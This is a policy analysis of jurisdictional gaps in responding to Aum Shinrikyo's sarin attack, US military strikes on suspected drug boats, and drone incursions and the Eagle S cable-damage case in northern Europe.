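That morning five Aum members punctured bags of sarin on five crowded trains. Japan's Ministry of Justice says in *地下鉄サリン事件*, its account of the attack, that Asahara ordered it to prevent a police raid, which press reports since January had made him fear. The police went ahead with the raid on 22 March. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, plus another victim who died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. Older accounts give 12 deaths because the court papers used that figure. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that purer sarin and a better way of spreading it could have killed tens of thousands.

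### How much the boundaries explain

Kakimi attributes the delay to his agency's lack of evidence to arrest suspects in the confinement cases and to the late involvement of the only force able to mount a large search. The second reason is a serious jurisdictional problem. The police knew about the sarin in November, but for more than three months the best-equipped force had no case in its own territory.

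Another boundary separated the police from the military. Detectives feared that officers could die raiding a sarin plant, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency, as Japan's defence ministry was then called. According to a Japanese television report, police did not practise with gas masks alongside soldiers until the day before the subway attack.

Even so, police caution and error seem to explain more of the outcome than jurisdiction does. The earliest chance to stop Aum was the Sakamoto case, where the Kanagawa police had jurisdiction, a victim with known enemies and a tip from inside the group. Prefectural borders do not explain why the Nagano police pursued the wrong man or why the Yamanashi police turned back at the compound gate. At the 15 December meeting, officials put off the search because they wanted to know more, and the forces with jurisdiction had still not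 searched by the end of the year. After the Tokyo police had a case, almost three more weeks passed without a search.

The claim that the Tokyo police had no case of their own is also questionable. According to the Senate staff's chronology, Aum members broke into the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department in November 1994 to steal driving-licence data. Most of Aum's crimes came to light only after the subway attack, so the Tokyo police may not have connected the break-in with the group. If so, they lacked information, and wider legal powers would not have supplied it.

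Some of the caution was justified. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so involving that force raised the risk of a leak. An early raid without protective equipment might also have gone badly, and the police had no precedent for a private group with a nerve agent. "We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). He still believes the police could have searched before completing the confinement investigations, because they already suspected that sarin was there.

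Information about Aum in Japan was therefore divided among jurisdictions until the autumn of 1994, when the National Police Agency brought it together. After that, the jurisdictional boundaries still gave hesitant officials a reason to keep waiting.

### The farm in Australia and the shopping in America

Aum's activity abroad came to the attention of a different set of authorities. In 1993 the group bought Banjawarn, a 500,000-acre sheep station in Western Australia. Asahara arrived that September with 24 followers and so much excess baggage that customs officers searched the whole party. The officers found acid in containers marked as hand soap and seized the chemicals, and a court fined two members about $1,750 each. The next month immigration officials, acting on information from the federal police, refused Asahara a new visa.

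Two other followers did get visas and stayed on the farm until April 1994. Inspectors from the state's Pastoral Board visited during those months and complained about fouled wells. Police tested the site only after the subway attack, and found traces of sarin in the soil and in the wool of dead sheep. The customs, immigration and farming officials had each done their jobs fairly well, but none of them was responsible for finding out what the group was making.

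Aum gained official registration in Russia in June 1992. A Russian parliamentary committee put its following there at 35,000, about twice as many as in Japan. The Justice Ministry annulled the registration in July 1994 on a technicality, but the Moscow city justice department registered the group again within weeks. Aum also acquired a Russian military transport helicopter, which passed through Japanese customs in 1994. Stories about large payments to Oleg Lobov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, remain unconfirmed. He admitted meeting Aum officials but said neither the foreign ministry nor the intelligence service had warned him about them.

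Aum's New York office sold fewer than 100 books a year and spent much of its effort buying equipment. In August 1993 it asked the Zygo Corporation in Connecticut for a laser measuring system with possible uses in nuclear weapons work. Zygo became suspicious, contacted the export licensing authorities and did not complete the sale. Another supplier sent sample gas masks to Japan without the required State Department licence, and others provided air filters and molecular modelling software. Two members trained as helicopter pilots in Florida.

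Export controls, whose drafters had governments in mind, could do little about some of these purchases. The rules for one software package restricted sales to certain countries, including China but not Japan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations observed that such rules do not affect a private group in an unrestricted country.

### Why American agencies were not looking

In June 1995, Senator Sam Nunn directed the subcommittee's minority staff to study Aum. Over five months they conducted hundreds of interviews and received briefings, some classified, from almost every major American police and intelligence agency. The staff concluded that none of these agencies had regarded Aum as dangerous before 20 March. One counterterrorism officer told them that "they simply were not on anybody's radar screen."

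The staff suggested that intelligence agencies had concentrated on governments seeking weapons of mass destruction. A religious group in a friendly democracy fell outside that search, and a few odd orders for laboratory equipment in America gave the police little reason to open a case. Aum came close to being a threat that no US agency was assigned to handle. The staff also warned that police and intelligence officers may not know what information the other needs, so simply telling them to share is less useful than it sounds.

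In January 1995 Kyle Olson, whom the staff describe as a non-government expert, argued that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next. His accurate forecast does not show that an agency would have believed him, but it suggests that someone asked to look could have reached the right conclusion from published information. Secrecy was therefore not the main difficulty. American authorities were watching Aum's New York office by 24 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offices of Japanese Sect Under Surveillance*.

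### What Japan changed in law

In April 1995, the Diet, Japan's parliament, made it a crime to produce or possess sarin, which no Japanese law had specifically banned before. Aum lost its religious recognition that October, and the Supreme Court made its dissolution as a religious corporation final in 1996.

Also in 1996, the Diet amended the Police Law to address the problem that had kept the Tokyo police out. A prefectural force may now act outside its prefecture, as far as necessary, against organised crime that spreads across prefectures. The head of the National Police Agency may instruct the forces involved how to divide the work. Under these rules, Tokyo detectives would not have had to wait for a crime in Tokyo, although someone would still have had to decide to send them.

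The government was more hesitant to act against the group itself. In 1997 an official panel declined to outlaw Aum under the Anti-Subversive Law. Two years later the Diet passed *無差別大量殺人行為を行った団体の規制に関する法律*, a law on groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. Officials may apply it only as far as public safety requires. It allows the Public Security Intelligence Agency, which has no power of arrest, to keep Aum's successors under observation. According to Gunma Prefecture's *凶悪事件を行った「オウム真理教」の動向と対策*, the current observation order runs until the end of January 2027 and about 1,650 followers remain.

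The division between national and prefectural police is still changing. An NPA plan of July 2023, circulated in Kagawa Prefectural Police's *警戒の空白を生じさせないために当面取り組むべき組織運営上の重点について* (2023), called for a larger national cyber investigation unit to handle cases that prefectural forces could not manage alone. In April 2026 the NPA replaced that plan with a wider reform programme, whose first item is a review of how the national agency and the prefectural forces work together.

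## Drug cartels between law enforcement and the armed forces

American agencies already knew about the drug cartels, whereas Japan's police had to find out who was making sarin. The law also set out each American agency's role in dealing with smuggling at sea, but most of the boats they knew about got through. In September 2025 the US government began to treat smugglers at sea as enemies in a war, and gave the armed forces part of a mission that had belonged to the Coast Guard and federal prosecutors.

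### How the older system worked

According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Defense Department began helping the police against drug smugglers in 1981 but took no direct part in stopping shipments until Congress gave it a duty in the defence act for fiscal 1989. The current rule, *Detection and monitoring of aerial and maritime transit of illegal drugs* in the United States Code, makes the department the "single lead agency" for detecting and monitoring drugs on their way to the United States by air or sea, which it must do in support of law enforcement. Its crews may intercept a vessel to identify it, communicate with it and direct it to a place that civilian officials have chosen. The rule does not mention arrests. The Coast Guard is the lead agency for stopping the drugs at sea.

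Joint Interagency Task Force South, in Key West, Florida, brings together the armed forces, police agencies and foreign partners. When an aircraft, ship or drone finds a suspicious boat, the task force tracks it and passes the contact to a vessel whose crew can board it.

The Coast Guard can both stop drug boats and arrest their crews because of its unusual legal status. In testimony to Congress, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) described itself as one of the six armed services, a federal law enforcement agency and a member of the intelligence community. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and its officers may search, seize and arrest on the high seas. Limits related to the Posse Comitatus Act bar Navy sailors from doing the same, so Navy ships on drug patrol carry a Coast Guard detachment to do the boarding. *Going to War with the Cartels*, from the Washington research institute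 CSIS, explains that the Coast Guard typically shoots out the engines of a boat that will not stop. The boarding party then questions the crew and collects evidence for the Justice Department, because without proper evidence prosecutors might have to release the suspects once they reach shore.

Partner countries often make the arrests themselves. The Watch, a military magazine, describes a chase that Colombian forces handed over to Panama. The smugglers threw cargo overboard, and the Panamanians recovered 49 bales of it. The boat then entered Costa Rica's waters, where the country's coast guard fired warning shots and boarded it. Partner countries contributed to about 80 per cent of the cocaine disruptions that the task force documented in fiscal 2024, according to U.S. Coast Guard testimony.

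The system was better at finding boats than at stopping them. In 2012 the task force disrupted about 20 per cent of the cocaine it knew to be heading for the United States. Its director, Rear Admiral Charles Michel, told reporters that he had too few ships to act on all his intelligence, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. General John Kelly, then head of Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America, estimated he needed 16 ships able to carry a helicopter to meet President Obama's target of cutting the traffic by 40 per cent, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. In fiscal 2016 the task force detected 4,700 possible shipments and selected a quarter of them for a ship or aircraft to pursue, the Washington Free Beacon reported. Kelly's successor, Admiral Kurt Tidd, told senators that his forces could intercept only about 25 per cent of known tracks (HSToday's *SOUTHCOM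 Commander*).

About three-quarters of the known traffic therefore went unstopped in those years. Commanders mostly blamed the shortage of ships, though the figures do not separate boats that escaped from boats that nobody was available to chase. The shortage persisted. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) found that the service missed its main drug interdiction target every year from fiscal 2015 to 2024. Coast Guard officials replied that the measure was poor, and they have begun using others. But from 2022 the service also moved ships and aircraft from drug patrols to stopping migrants, mostly from Haiti and Cuba.

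More ships would not have caught the people running the trade, because they were seldom on the boats. Nicolás Sierra Santana, who leads a Mexican group called Los Viagras, has been under indictment in Washington since June 2025, with a $5 million reward for information leading to his capture. American prosecutors had the duty to pursue men like him on land abroad, but an indictment gave them little power to do so in Michoacán.

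### From suspects to enemies

In February 2025 the State Department designated eight criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations. Six were Mexican: the Sinaloa, Jalisco New Generation, Gulf and Northeast cartels, Cárteles Unidos and La Nueva Familia Michoacana. The others were Tren de Aragua, from Venezuela, and the Salvadoran gang MS-13. In July 2026 the government added Los Viagras and the Juárez Cartel, which has long controlled a crossing opposite El Paso, Texas (CBS News' *U.S. designates 2 more Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organizations*).

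A terrorist designation gives officials extra powers under criminal, immigration and sanctions law but does not authorise military force. By the summer of 2025, however, President Trump had secretly ordered the armed forces to carry out lethal operations against designated cartels. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the old method of intercepting boats "doesn't work" and that blowing them up would work.

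On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a boat that it said belonged to Tren de Aragua, killing all 11 people on board. Two survived the first strike and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The White House confirmed the second strike and said it was lawful and ensured that the boat was destroyed, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026). About a month later the administration notified Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with cartels it did not name. The term means a war between a state and an organised armed group. The notice also described suspected smugglers as "unlawful combatants".

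The strikes have continued in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, but they became less frequent after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom Washington had accused of leading a cartel. An attack in the Caribbean on 30 November 2026 killed six people. It was the 73rd the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), and brought the death toll to at least 246 by the Associated Press's count or 249 by United Press International's. The military has released videos of many strikes but little evidence that the boats carried drugs.

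Since August 2026 a new headquarters under Southern Command, Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere, has directed the attacks. The older task force in Key West still tracks boats so that they can be boarded. *Navy's unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026) describes an October 2025 seizure, during the strike campaign, in which an unmanned Navy vessel followed a target that Key West had chosen and a Navy ship seized the cocaine. Both operations now run in the same waters, although the attacks are meant to kill the crews that investigators need alive for questioning and trial. Smuggling at sea has therefore become what this report calls a contested threat.

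### The legal dispute

The government has kept its main legal opinion classified, but its case is known from notices to Congress, statements at the United Nations and press reports. It argues that the cartels have killed tens of thousands of Americans with their drugs, that they are armed, well organised and have their own paramilitary forces, and that some governments in the region cannot or will not stop them. It says the cumulative effect of the cartels' actions amounts to an armed attack, against which Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence. On this view, the United States is in an armed conflict, soldiers may treat the crews as enemy fighters, and the president may order this as commander in chief. Presidents of both parties have used force without asking Congress, and CSIS cites the Biden administration's frequent strikes on the Houthis in Yemen.

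The argument for the strikes relies heavily on a comparison with al-Qaeda. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, calls the cartels the al-Qaeda of the Western Hemisphere. Indictments did little against al-Qaeda before 2001, and five administrations have since accepted that the United States can be at war with a group that is not a state. A supporter of the strikes could add that drugs kill more Americans in a year than al-Qaeda has in its entire history, and that decades of arrests at sea left the trade intact.

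In *Armed Conflict?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Waxman accepts that the cartels may be a grave threat and that the armed forces may have a part in dealing with them. But he thinks the comparison with al-Qaeda fails, because al-Qaeda had declared war on the United States and attacked its warships, embassies and military headquarters, while the cartels smuggle drugs for money. He also finds it unclear whether the White House recognises any limit to its theory.

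*The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a report published for the American Society of International Law, sets out the critics' case more fully. It argues that an armed attack requires at least a use of force, normally by military means, and that selling drugs does not qualify, however many people the drugs kill. It adds that self-defence must be necessary, and that the Coast Guard could have stopped the boats by less violent means. Nor, in its view, are the strikes justified by the claim that other governments are unwilling or unable to act, because that doctrine justifies entering another state's territory, and the military hit these boats in international waters.

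On this view, there is no armed conflict either. An armed conflict requires sustained fighting between organised forces, and an American intelligence assessment of April 2025 described Tren de Aragua as a decentralised network of loosely organised cells. Even in an armed conflict, soldiers may target only people who take part in the fighting, and steering a boat full of cocaine hardly counts as that. Pentagon officials reportedly told Congress that a target need only be within "three hops" of a known member of a designated group. If there is no armed conflict, or the crews are not fighters, killing them when they pose no immediate threat to life is murder.

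Congress authorised the war against al-Qaeda in 2001 but has not authorised this campaign. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. As that deadline approached, the administration told Congress that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities". This is hard to reconcile with the claim of an armed conflict, though the two do not strictly contradict each other because "hostilities" has its own meaning in the resolution. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end the campaign.

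The US government's strongest legal argument is presidential practice, because presidents have often used force without congressional approval and Congress has seldom stopped them. Its claim that drug smuggling amounts to an armed attack is much weaker. If deaths from a smuggled product that people choose to buy count as an attack, it is hard to exclude any other deadly trade. The second strike on 2 September is difficult to defend even if the government is right about everything else, since the law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. The Pentagon and several Republicans in Congress say the two men targeted in that strike may not have stopped fighting.

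The boats and their cargo were much the same in September 2025 as in August, but the government had put the crews in a different legal category, which determined which agency dealt with them. Officials who disagreed had little room to object because an executive order of February 2025 had made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all federal employees in their work. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who ran Southern Command, announced his retirement after one year. Anonymous officials said he had raised concerns about the strikes, but a Pentagon spokesman denied this. *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US operations involving strikes on alleged drug boats* (Schiciano, 2026) reports that Hegseth thought the admiral was moving too slowly.

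### What the inspector general will examine

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began a review of the strikes on his office's own initiative. It is examining whether Southern Command followed the military's six-phase targeting cycle, in which commanders set an objective, develop a list of targets, analyse which weapons suit them, decide and assign forces, carry out the attack and assess the result. The office has not said when it will finish.

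The review does not cover whether the strikes are legal. Inspectors could therefore find that officers followed the correct procedure in choosing each boat, and never consider whether the people aboard were lawful targets. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who has read the files on roughly the first 46 strikes, sees a "profound mismatch" between the strikes and the assumptions in the classified legal opinion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon's internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. Checking the targeting steps might reveal some of that mismatch if the intelligence about particular boats proves weak.

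The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths cannot show whether strikes on the boats killed civilians by mistake, because the government classes everyone on board as a combatant. In August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged that American operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, none of them on the boats (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). Government officials who spoke to Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, called the count "sickening" and a "joke".

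### Have the strikes reduced the flow of drugs?

Official seizure figures reached a record in 2025, but the timing gives little reason to credit the military's strikes on boats, which began on 2 September. *Cocaine interdiction record broken, and the year isn't over!* (Varner, 2025), published by the Key West task force that day, reported that the task force had supported the disruption of 402.7 tonnes of cocaine by 28 August. Diálogo Américas' *Panama Leads Successful Joint Operation Targeting Illicit Drug Trafficking* puts the total for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September, at 455.8 tonnes. If both counts cover the same fiscal year, as they appear to, about 88 per cent of the record total came before the first strike.

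Seapower's *Coast Guard Sets Record with Amount of Cocaine Seized in FY25* (2025) reports that the Coast Guard seized nearly 510,000 pounds (about 231 tonnes) of cocaine in the same fiscal year, three times its annual average. The task force's total probably includes some of this cocaine. The record suggests that Rubio's statement that interception does not work is too sweeping, but it does not refute him, because seizures can rise either when crews catch a larger share of the boats or when more cocaine is at sea.

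The same ambiguity weakens the government's later claims. Asked about people who think the strikes are ineffective, Terrance Cole, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), cited a 30 per cent rise in seizures. If the strikes were deterring smugglers at sea, the Coast Guard should eventually have less to seize. A Coast Guard officer told CBS News in the same report that he saw no sign of the drug trade slowing and expected 2026 to be busier than 2025. Seizure totals cannot show whether cocaine has become scarcer. Street prices would be a better test, because a real shortage should make the drug more expensive or less pure.

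Any effect on overdose deaths is likely to be small. Fentanyl, the main cause, mostly comes overland from Mexico, where traffickers make it with chemicals from China and India. The boats in the Caribbean mostly carry Colombian cocaine bound for Europe, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels*, while the main cocaine route to the United States runs up the Pacific coast and through Mexico.

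### What the change closed and what it opened

Unless the strikes deter many other crews from sailing, they close very little of the gap that commanders had complained about for years. An aircraft can destroy a boat that no cutter could reach in time, and nobody has to board it. But the military has announced about five strikes a month, while the task force detected nearly 400 possible shipments a month in fiscal 2016.

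CSIS recommended the more direct remedy of giving the Coast Guard 3,000 more people in the following year and speeding up its new cutters. That would have kept people with powers of arrest at sea, but it would have been slow, because the first new cutter was not due to enter service until the end of 2026.

When the Coast Guard stops a suspected drug boat, investigators can usually question the crew and prosecutors can show the cargo to a jury. A missile strike destroys most of this evidence, including anything the crew might have said about who hired them. Intelligence officers also lose a source, so the strikes may make it harder to find other boats.

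The new arrangement does not make clear how to treat survivors. The military could detain them if they are enemy fighters, or prosecutors could charge them if they are smugglers. The United States has instead let some return home. Critics take this as a sign that the evidence was weak, though it may also reflect the difficulty of prosecuting someone after a military attack. After a strike on 8 May 2026 left one survivor, the Coast Guard had to search for him, and it was not clear whether it found him.

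Mistakes are also harder to correct after a military strike than after a Coast Guard stop, when the crew can let a suspicious boat go if the search finds nothing. Soon after the first strike, CSIS warned that forces that shoot first would sooner or later hit the wrong people. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike have since sued the government, as have the families of two Trinidadians who died in another (CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*). The courts may eventually examine evidence about those boats that the inspector general's review leaves out.

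Several governments suspended intelligence sharing connected with the strikes because they doubted that they were legal. The suspensions could do more damage than the loss of evidence, because many of the task force's seizures depended on partners. Southern Command now works with a coalition of 18 countries, and in September 2026 Rubio promised to seek regional allies' approval for such attacks. He kept the option of acting alone, and the decision will be made case by case. It is too early to tell whether the new coalition makes up for the suspended intelligence sharing.

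The boat strikes do not reach the drug trade on land. Finding a fentanyl laboratory in Mexico requires the cooperation of the Mexican authorities, and attacking one without their consent would violate Mexico's sovereignty. Inside the United States, the police, the DEA and prosecutors still handle drug trafficking. In 2026, U.S. prosecutors also indicted ten current and former officials from the Mexican state of Sinaloa for alleged ties to the cartel there. The indictments put more pressure on President Claudia Sheinbaum than any boat strike had.

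Mexico has gone further than the United States in giving police work to soldiers, and has changed its laws to do so. President Felipe Calderón sent the army against the cartels in December 2006, partly because they had corrupted so many police officers. In 2019 Mexico replaced its federal police with a National Guard that was legally civilian but drew most of its members from the armed forces. The Supreme Court struck down an attempt to put the Guard under the defence ministry in 2023, but Congress put it there the next year by amending the constitution. Guard members can make arrests, which the US Navy cannot do when it finds smugglers. Even so, the results have been poor. Murders rose from fewer than 10,000 in 2007 to more than 30,000 a year by 2018, though researchers disagree about how much of this the army's campaign caused. Soldiers can detain suspects, but convictions require detectives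 and prosecutors, and most murders in Mexico still go unpunished.

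## Drones and damaged cables in Europe

The American government shifted responsibility for drug smugglers from one agency to another by deciding that they were enemies, but governments in northern Europe have struggled to decide what they were facing. In December 2024 a tanker's anchor cut five cables on the floor of the Gulf of Finland, and in autumn 2025 reports of unidentified drones closed airports in Denmark and Germany. Nobody could tell at first whether these were accidents, crimes or attacks by a foreign state, and a different agency would have been in charge in each case.

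### Drones over Danish airports

On the evening of 22 September 2025, witnesses at Copenhagen Airport reported two or three large drones, and air traffic stopped for nearly four hours. The police were responsible for responding, but chose not to shoot because passengers, parked aircraft and fuel stores lay below. The drones disappeared before anyone could trace the pilots. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called it the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure so far. She would not rule out Russia, which denied involvement.

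Two nights later, reports of drones came from Aalborg, where the civilian airport shares its runways with an air base, and from Skrydstrup, where Denmark keeps its fighter jets. More came on 26 September from Karup, the country's largest military base. Troels Lund Poulsen, the defence minister, spoke of a hybrid attack by a professional actor but said he had no evidence that Russia was behind it.

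The armed forces guard their own bases. At a civilian airport the police lead, and soldiers help when the police ask. A drone can cross from one area to the other in less than a minute, and at Aalborg the civilian airport and the military air base share a site.

Danish law allowed soldiers to help the police, but they had little equipment for it, since Denmark had given up its last ground-based air-defence missiles in the 2000s. For the meeting of European leaders in Copenhagen on 1 October, Sweden lent anti-drone equipment and Germany sent a frigate. The Danish government also banned civilian drone flights that week, so that the police could treat any drone they saw as suspicious. In Denmark, the shortage of equipment seems to have mattered at least as much as the boundary between police and soldiers.

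### Who may shoot down a drone in Germany

Germany's armed forces had more equipment but were less free to use it. On the evening of 2 October 2025, drone sightings stopped flights at Munich airport and stranded nearly 3,000 passengers. The airport closed again the next evening, when police patrols saw two drones near the runways. The drones flew off before the officers could identify them. German media also reported sightings at a military site in nearby Erding.

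Three forces shared responsibility for that small area. The federal police protect the airport, the Bavarian police cover the land around it, and the armed forces guard their own sites. The armed forces had the better radar and weapons, but Germany's constitution allows the armed forces to be used at home only where it expressly says so. The main exception that could apply to an aircraft lets them help the police in a natural disaster or an "especially grave accident".

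Parliament had tried to widen that exception in 2005 with an aviation security law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision in 2006. It held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, and that the constitution did not allow soldiers to use military weapons when helping the police. In 2012 the court relaxed the restriction on military weapons for emergencies of catastrophic proportions. The rest of the law let air force pilots force an aircraft off course, threaten it or fire warning shots. Those measures are meant to influence a pilot on board, but a drone's operator may be several miles away.

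The court's most serious objection does not apply to drones, because they carry no passengers. In October 2025 the cabinet approved a bill giving the federal police clearer powers to jam drones or bring them down. In November it approved a bill to amend the aviation security law so that soldiers supporting the police could use weapons against drones to prevent an especially grave accident. The police bill gives better tools to the agency already responsible for responding, while the military bill lets the armed forces do more at home with the tools they already have. The military power would still be limited to emergencies, and a drone that only photographs a barracks or delays some flights may not meet that threshold.

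On 17 December 2025 the German federal and state governments opened a joint drone defence centre in Berlin, where police, soldiers and intelligence officers work together to compare sightings and decide who should respond. They keep their separate powers, as the German rule dividing intelligence from policing requires. The centre should help them connect related sightings, because three offices would otherwise separately record a drone seen over a port, a barracks and a power station in one night. But a drone may be gone in ten minutes, too soon for the centre to help much, so the nearest patrol needs its own equipment and permission to use it.

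Many of the drones may never have existed. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the trade site Dronewatch reviewed about 60 reported incidents in 11 European countries that autumn and found no confirmed drone in most of them. People had mistaken stars, ships and ordinary aircraft for drones, and reports multiplied after heavy newspaper coverage. A controller who hears of a drone near the runway has to stop traffic before anyone can check the report, because ignoring a real drone could lead to a crash. A false report can therefore close an airport, and a minister who calls the incident an attack the same evening does so without knowing whether there was a drone.

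### Christmas Day in the Gulf of Finland

A damaged cable at least leaves physical evidence. The Cook Islands-flagged tanker *Eagle S* left the Russian port of Ust-Luga for the Mediterranean in December 2024. It belonged to what officials call Russia's shadow fleet, ageing ships with obscure owners that carry sanctioned oil. According to the indictment reproduced in *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), the ship's port-side anchor fell to the seabed because worn and rusted fastenings gave way. The ship slowed markedly but kept going.

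At 12.26 pm on 25 December the ship's anchor broke EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. Finnish officials radioed the ship at 3.20 pm to ask about its anchors, and two officers answered that both were up and secure. Between 6.04 and 6.44 pm the anchor damaged four telecommunications cables. The crew raised the chain on Finnish orders at about 6.50 pm, and the anchor, which weighed more than ten tonnes, came off. It had scraped along the seabed for about 90 kilometres.

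The authorities thus had more than two and a half hours between the false answer and the next break. They suspected the right ship, but it was outside Finland's territorial sea, in the exclusive economic zone, where foreign ships keep most of the freedom they have on the high seas. The coastal state controls activities such as fishing and drilling in this zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles. In its territorial sea, which is up to 12 nautical miles wide, it has nearly the same authority as on land.

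Finland got round this by persuading the ship to move. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), a legal analysis by Johannes Ipsen in EJIL: Talk!, explains that officials urged the crew to enter the territorial sea, where the Finnish Defence Forces and Coast Guard boarded the ship. LB.ua's *Yle* (2026), which relays the Finnish broadcaster's reporting, attributes the boarding to a special police unit and a Border Guard team, and dates it to 26 December. The boarders came down from helicopters, and the crew did not resist.

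Finland's National Bureau of Investigation, part of the police, then seized the ship as part of a criminal inquiry. Customs ran its own investigation, which it had closed by mid-January. The transport agency inspected the tanker and on 8 January detained it until the owner repaired its faults. The Border Guard escorted it back to sea on 2 March. Each agency used its existing powers, and there is little sign that they obstructed one another.

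The police part of the operation cost almost €1.4 million, about 80 per cent of it overtime and similar payments because officers had to work over Christmas, according to ERR's *Eagle S-i hõivamise operatsioon läks Soomele maksma 1,4 miljonit eurot*. The owners of EstLink 2 put their repair bill at €55.3 million. Finland's interior ministry believes that quick action prevented more damage, which seems plausible because the ship was still dragging its anchor when officials ordered the crew to raise it.

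### Why the first court would not try the officers

On 11 August 2025 prosecutors charged the captain and the first and second officers with aggravated interference with communications and aggravated criminal mischief, a Finnish offence that covers serious danger to energy supplies and similar services. They asked for at least two and a half years in prison for each man.

The prosecutors argued that the officers knew the anchor gear was in poor repair, ignored the obvious reason for the loss of speed, and deliberately neglected their duties. They did not claim that the officers had meant to cut cables or had acted on anyone's orders. The officers denied the allegations. The second officer said the chief engineer had blamed a mechanical fault, and the first officer said he had answered the radio call in good faith because nobody had lowered the anchor since the ship left port. All three also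 argued that Finland had no right to try them.

On 3 October 2025 the Helsinki District Court agreed with the defendants that it lacked jurisdiction and dismissed the case. Finnish law treats an offence as committed both where the offender acted and where its legally defined consequence occurred, so the judges had to decide what harm the broken cables had done in Finland.

The court found that the damage fell short of criminal mischief because Finland's precautions had worked so well. A lawyer for Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator, compared the loss of EstLink 2 to the loss of a nuclear power station. But blackouts would have required cold, windless weather and other serious faults at the same time, and would have lasted only a few hours. The cable had been carrying electricity out of Finland when it failed, and the telecommunications companies had rerouted most of their traffic. The financial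 losses were large enough for the lesser charge of aggravated criminal damage and for the communications charge, so Finnish law could apply to the case on those grounds.

International law then removed that jurisdiction. Under Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the state whose flag the ship flies, or the state of which the accused is a citizen, may prosecute the crew for a collision "or any other incident of navigation" on the high seas. Another article extends this rule to the exclusive economic zone. In the case of the *Eagle S*, only the Cook Islands, Georgia or India could therefore prosecute.

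The rule began as a sensible response to a collision in 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed it. Shipowners and seamen feared that an officer could be tried, possibly more than once, in any country whose citizens he had harmed, and governments later reversed the result by treaty.

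The treaty does not define an "incident of navigation". The District Court relied partly on a 1956 commentary by the UN lawyers who prepared the earlier version of the rule, who gave damage to submarine cables as an example. It also cited an arbitration between Italy and India, in which the tribunal had tied the phrase to a ship's movement or manoeuvring. An anchor dragging behind a moving tanker fits that description. The prosecutors argued that the rule did not apply to intentional crimes, but the judges found no such exception in the text.

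Article 113 supported the same conclusion. It obliges every state to punish its own ships and the people under its jurisdiction for breaking cables on the high seas wilfully or through culpable negligence. Outside Finland's territorial waters, the Finnish law implementing the article covered only Finnish ships, citizens and companies. The court took this to mean that parliament had left foreign ships to other countries.

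The ruling left Finnish prosecutors solely responsible for a case they could not bring to trial, making them a mismatched owner in this report's terms. The Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, had the power to prosecute but had lost no cable. Shipowners often choose such countries because the rules are light. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, warned that where a flag state does not care, crews could go on breaking cables without consequences. The Finnish state also had to pay about €193,000 towards the three officers' legal costs.

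Moving the tanker into Finnish waters solved the problem of boarding it but did not give the court jurisdiction over the alleged offences, which had taken place before the ship arrived. For that reason, the judges thought it irrelevant whether the ship had come in freely or under pressure.

### The appeal, and a second ship

On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling on jurisdiction. Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, reports that the judges accepted that the anchor fell by accident and that Finland could not have prosecuted anyone for that. But they found that the treaty's protection for accidents no longer applied once the crew had given the authorities a false answer about the anchors and sailed on.

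This is a reasonable reading of a rule meant to protect sailors from foreign courts after an accident, but it depends heavily on a radio call. A ship that breaks one cable and stops, or breaks several before anyone contacts it, might still be outside Finland's jurisdiction. A lawyer for the officers could also fairly ask why dragging an anchor counts as part of the ship's movement before the call but not after it. It would therefore help coastguards to radio ships early and keep the recordings.

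The case has returned to the District Court, but nearly two years after the cables broke, no court has decided whether the officers committed any offence. They have left Finland. In late October LB.ua reported that they and the shipping company had asked the Supreme Court for leave to appeal and were awaiting its answer.

A newer case, that of the cargo ship *Fitburg*, moved faster. On 31 December 2025 the ship, sailing from St Petersburg to Haifa under the flag of St Vincent and the Grenadines, dragged its anchor chain and anchor shank for about 130 kilometres across the Gulf of Finland. It crossed a gas pipeline and nine cables, two of which it damaged. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court convicted the captain and the boatswain of aggravated criminal mischief, according to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026).

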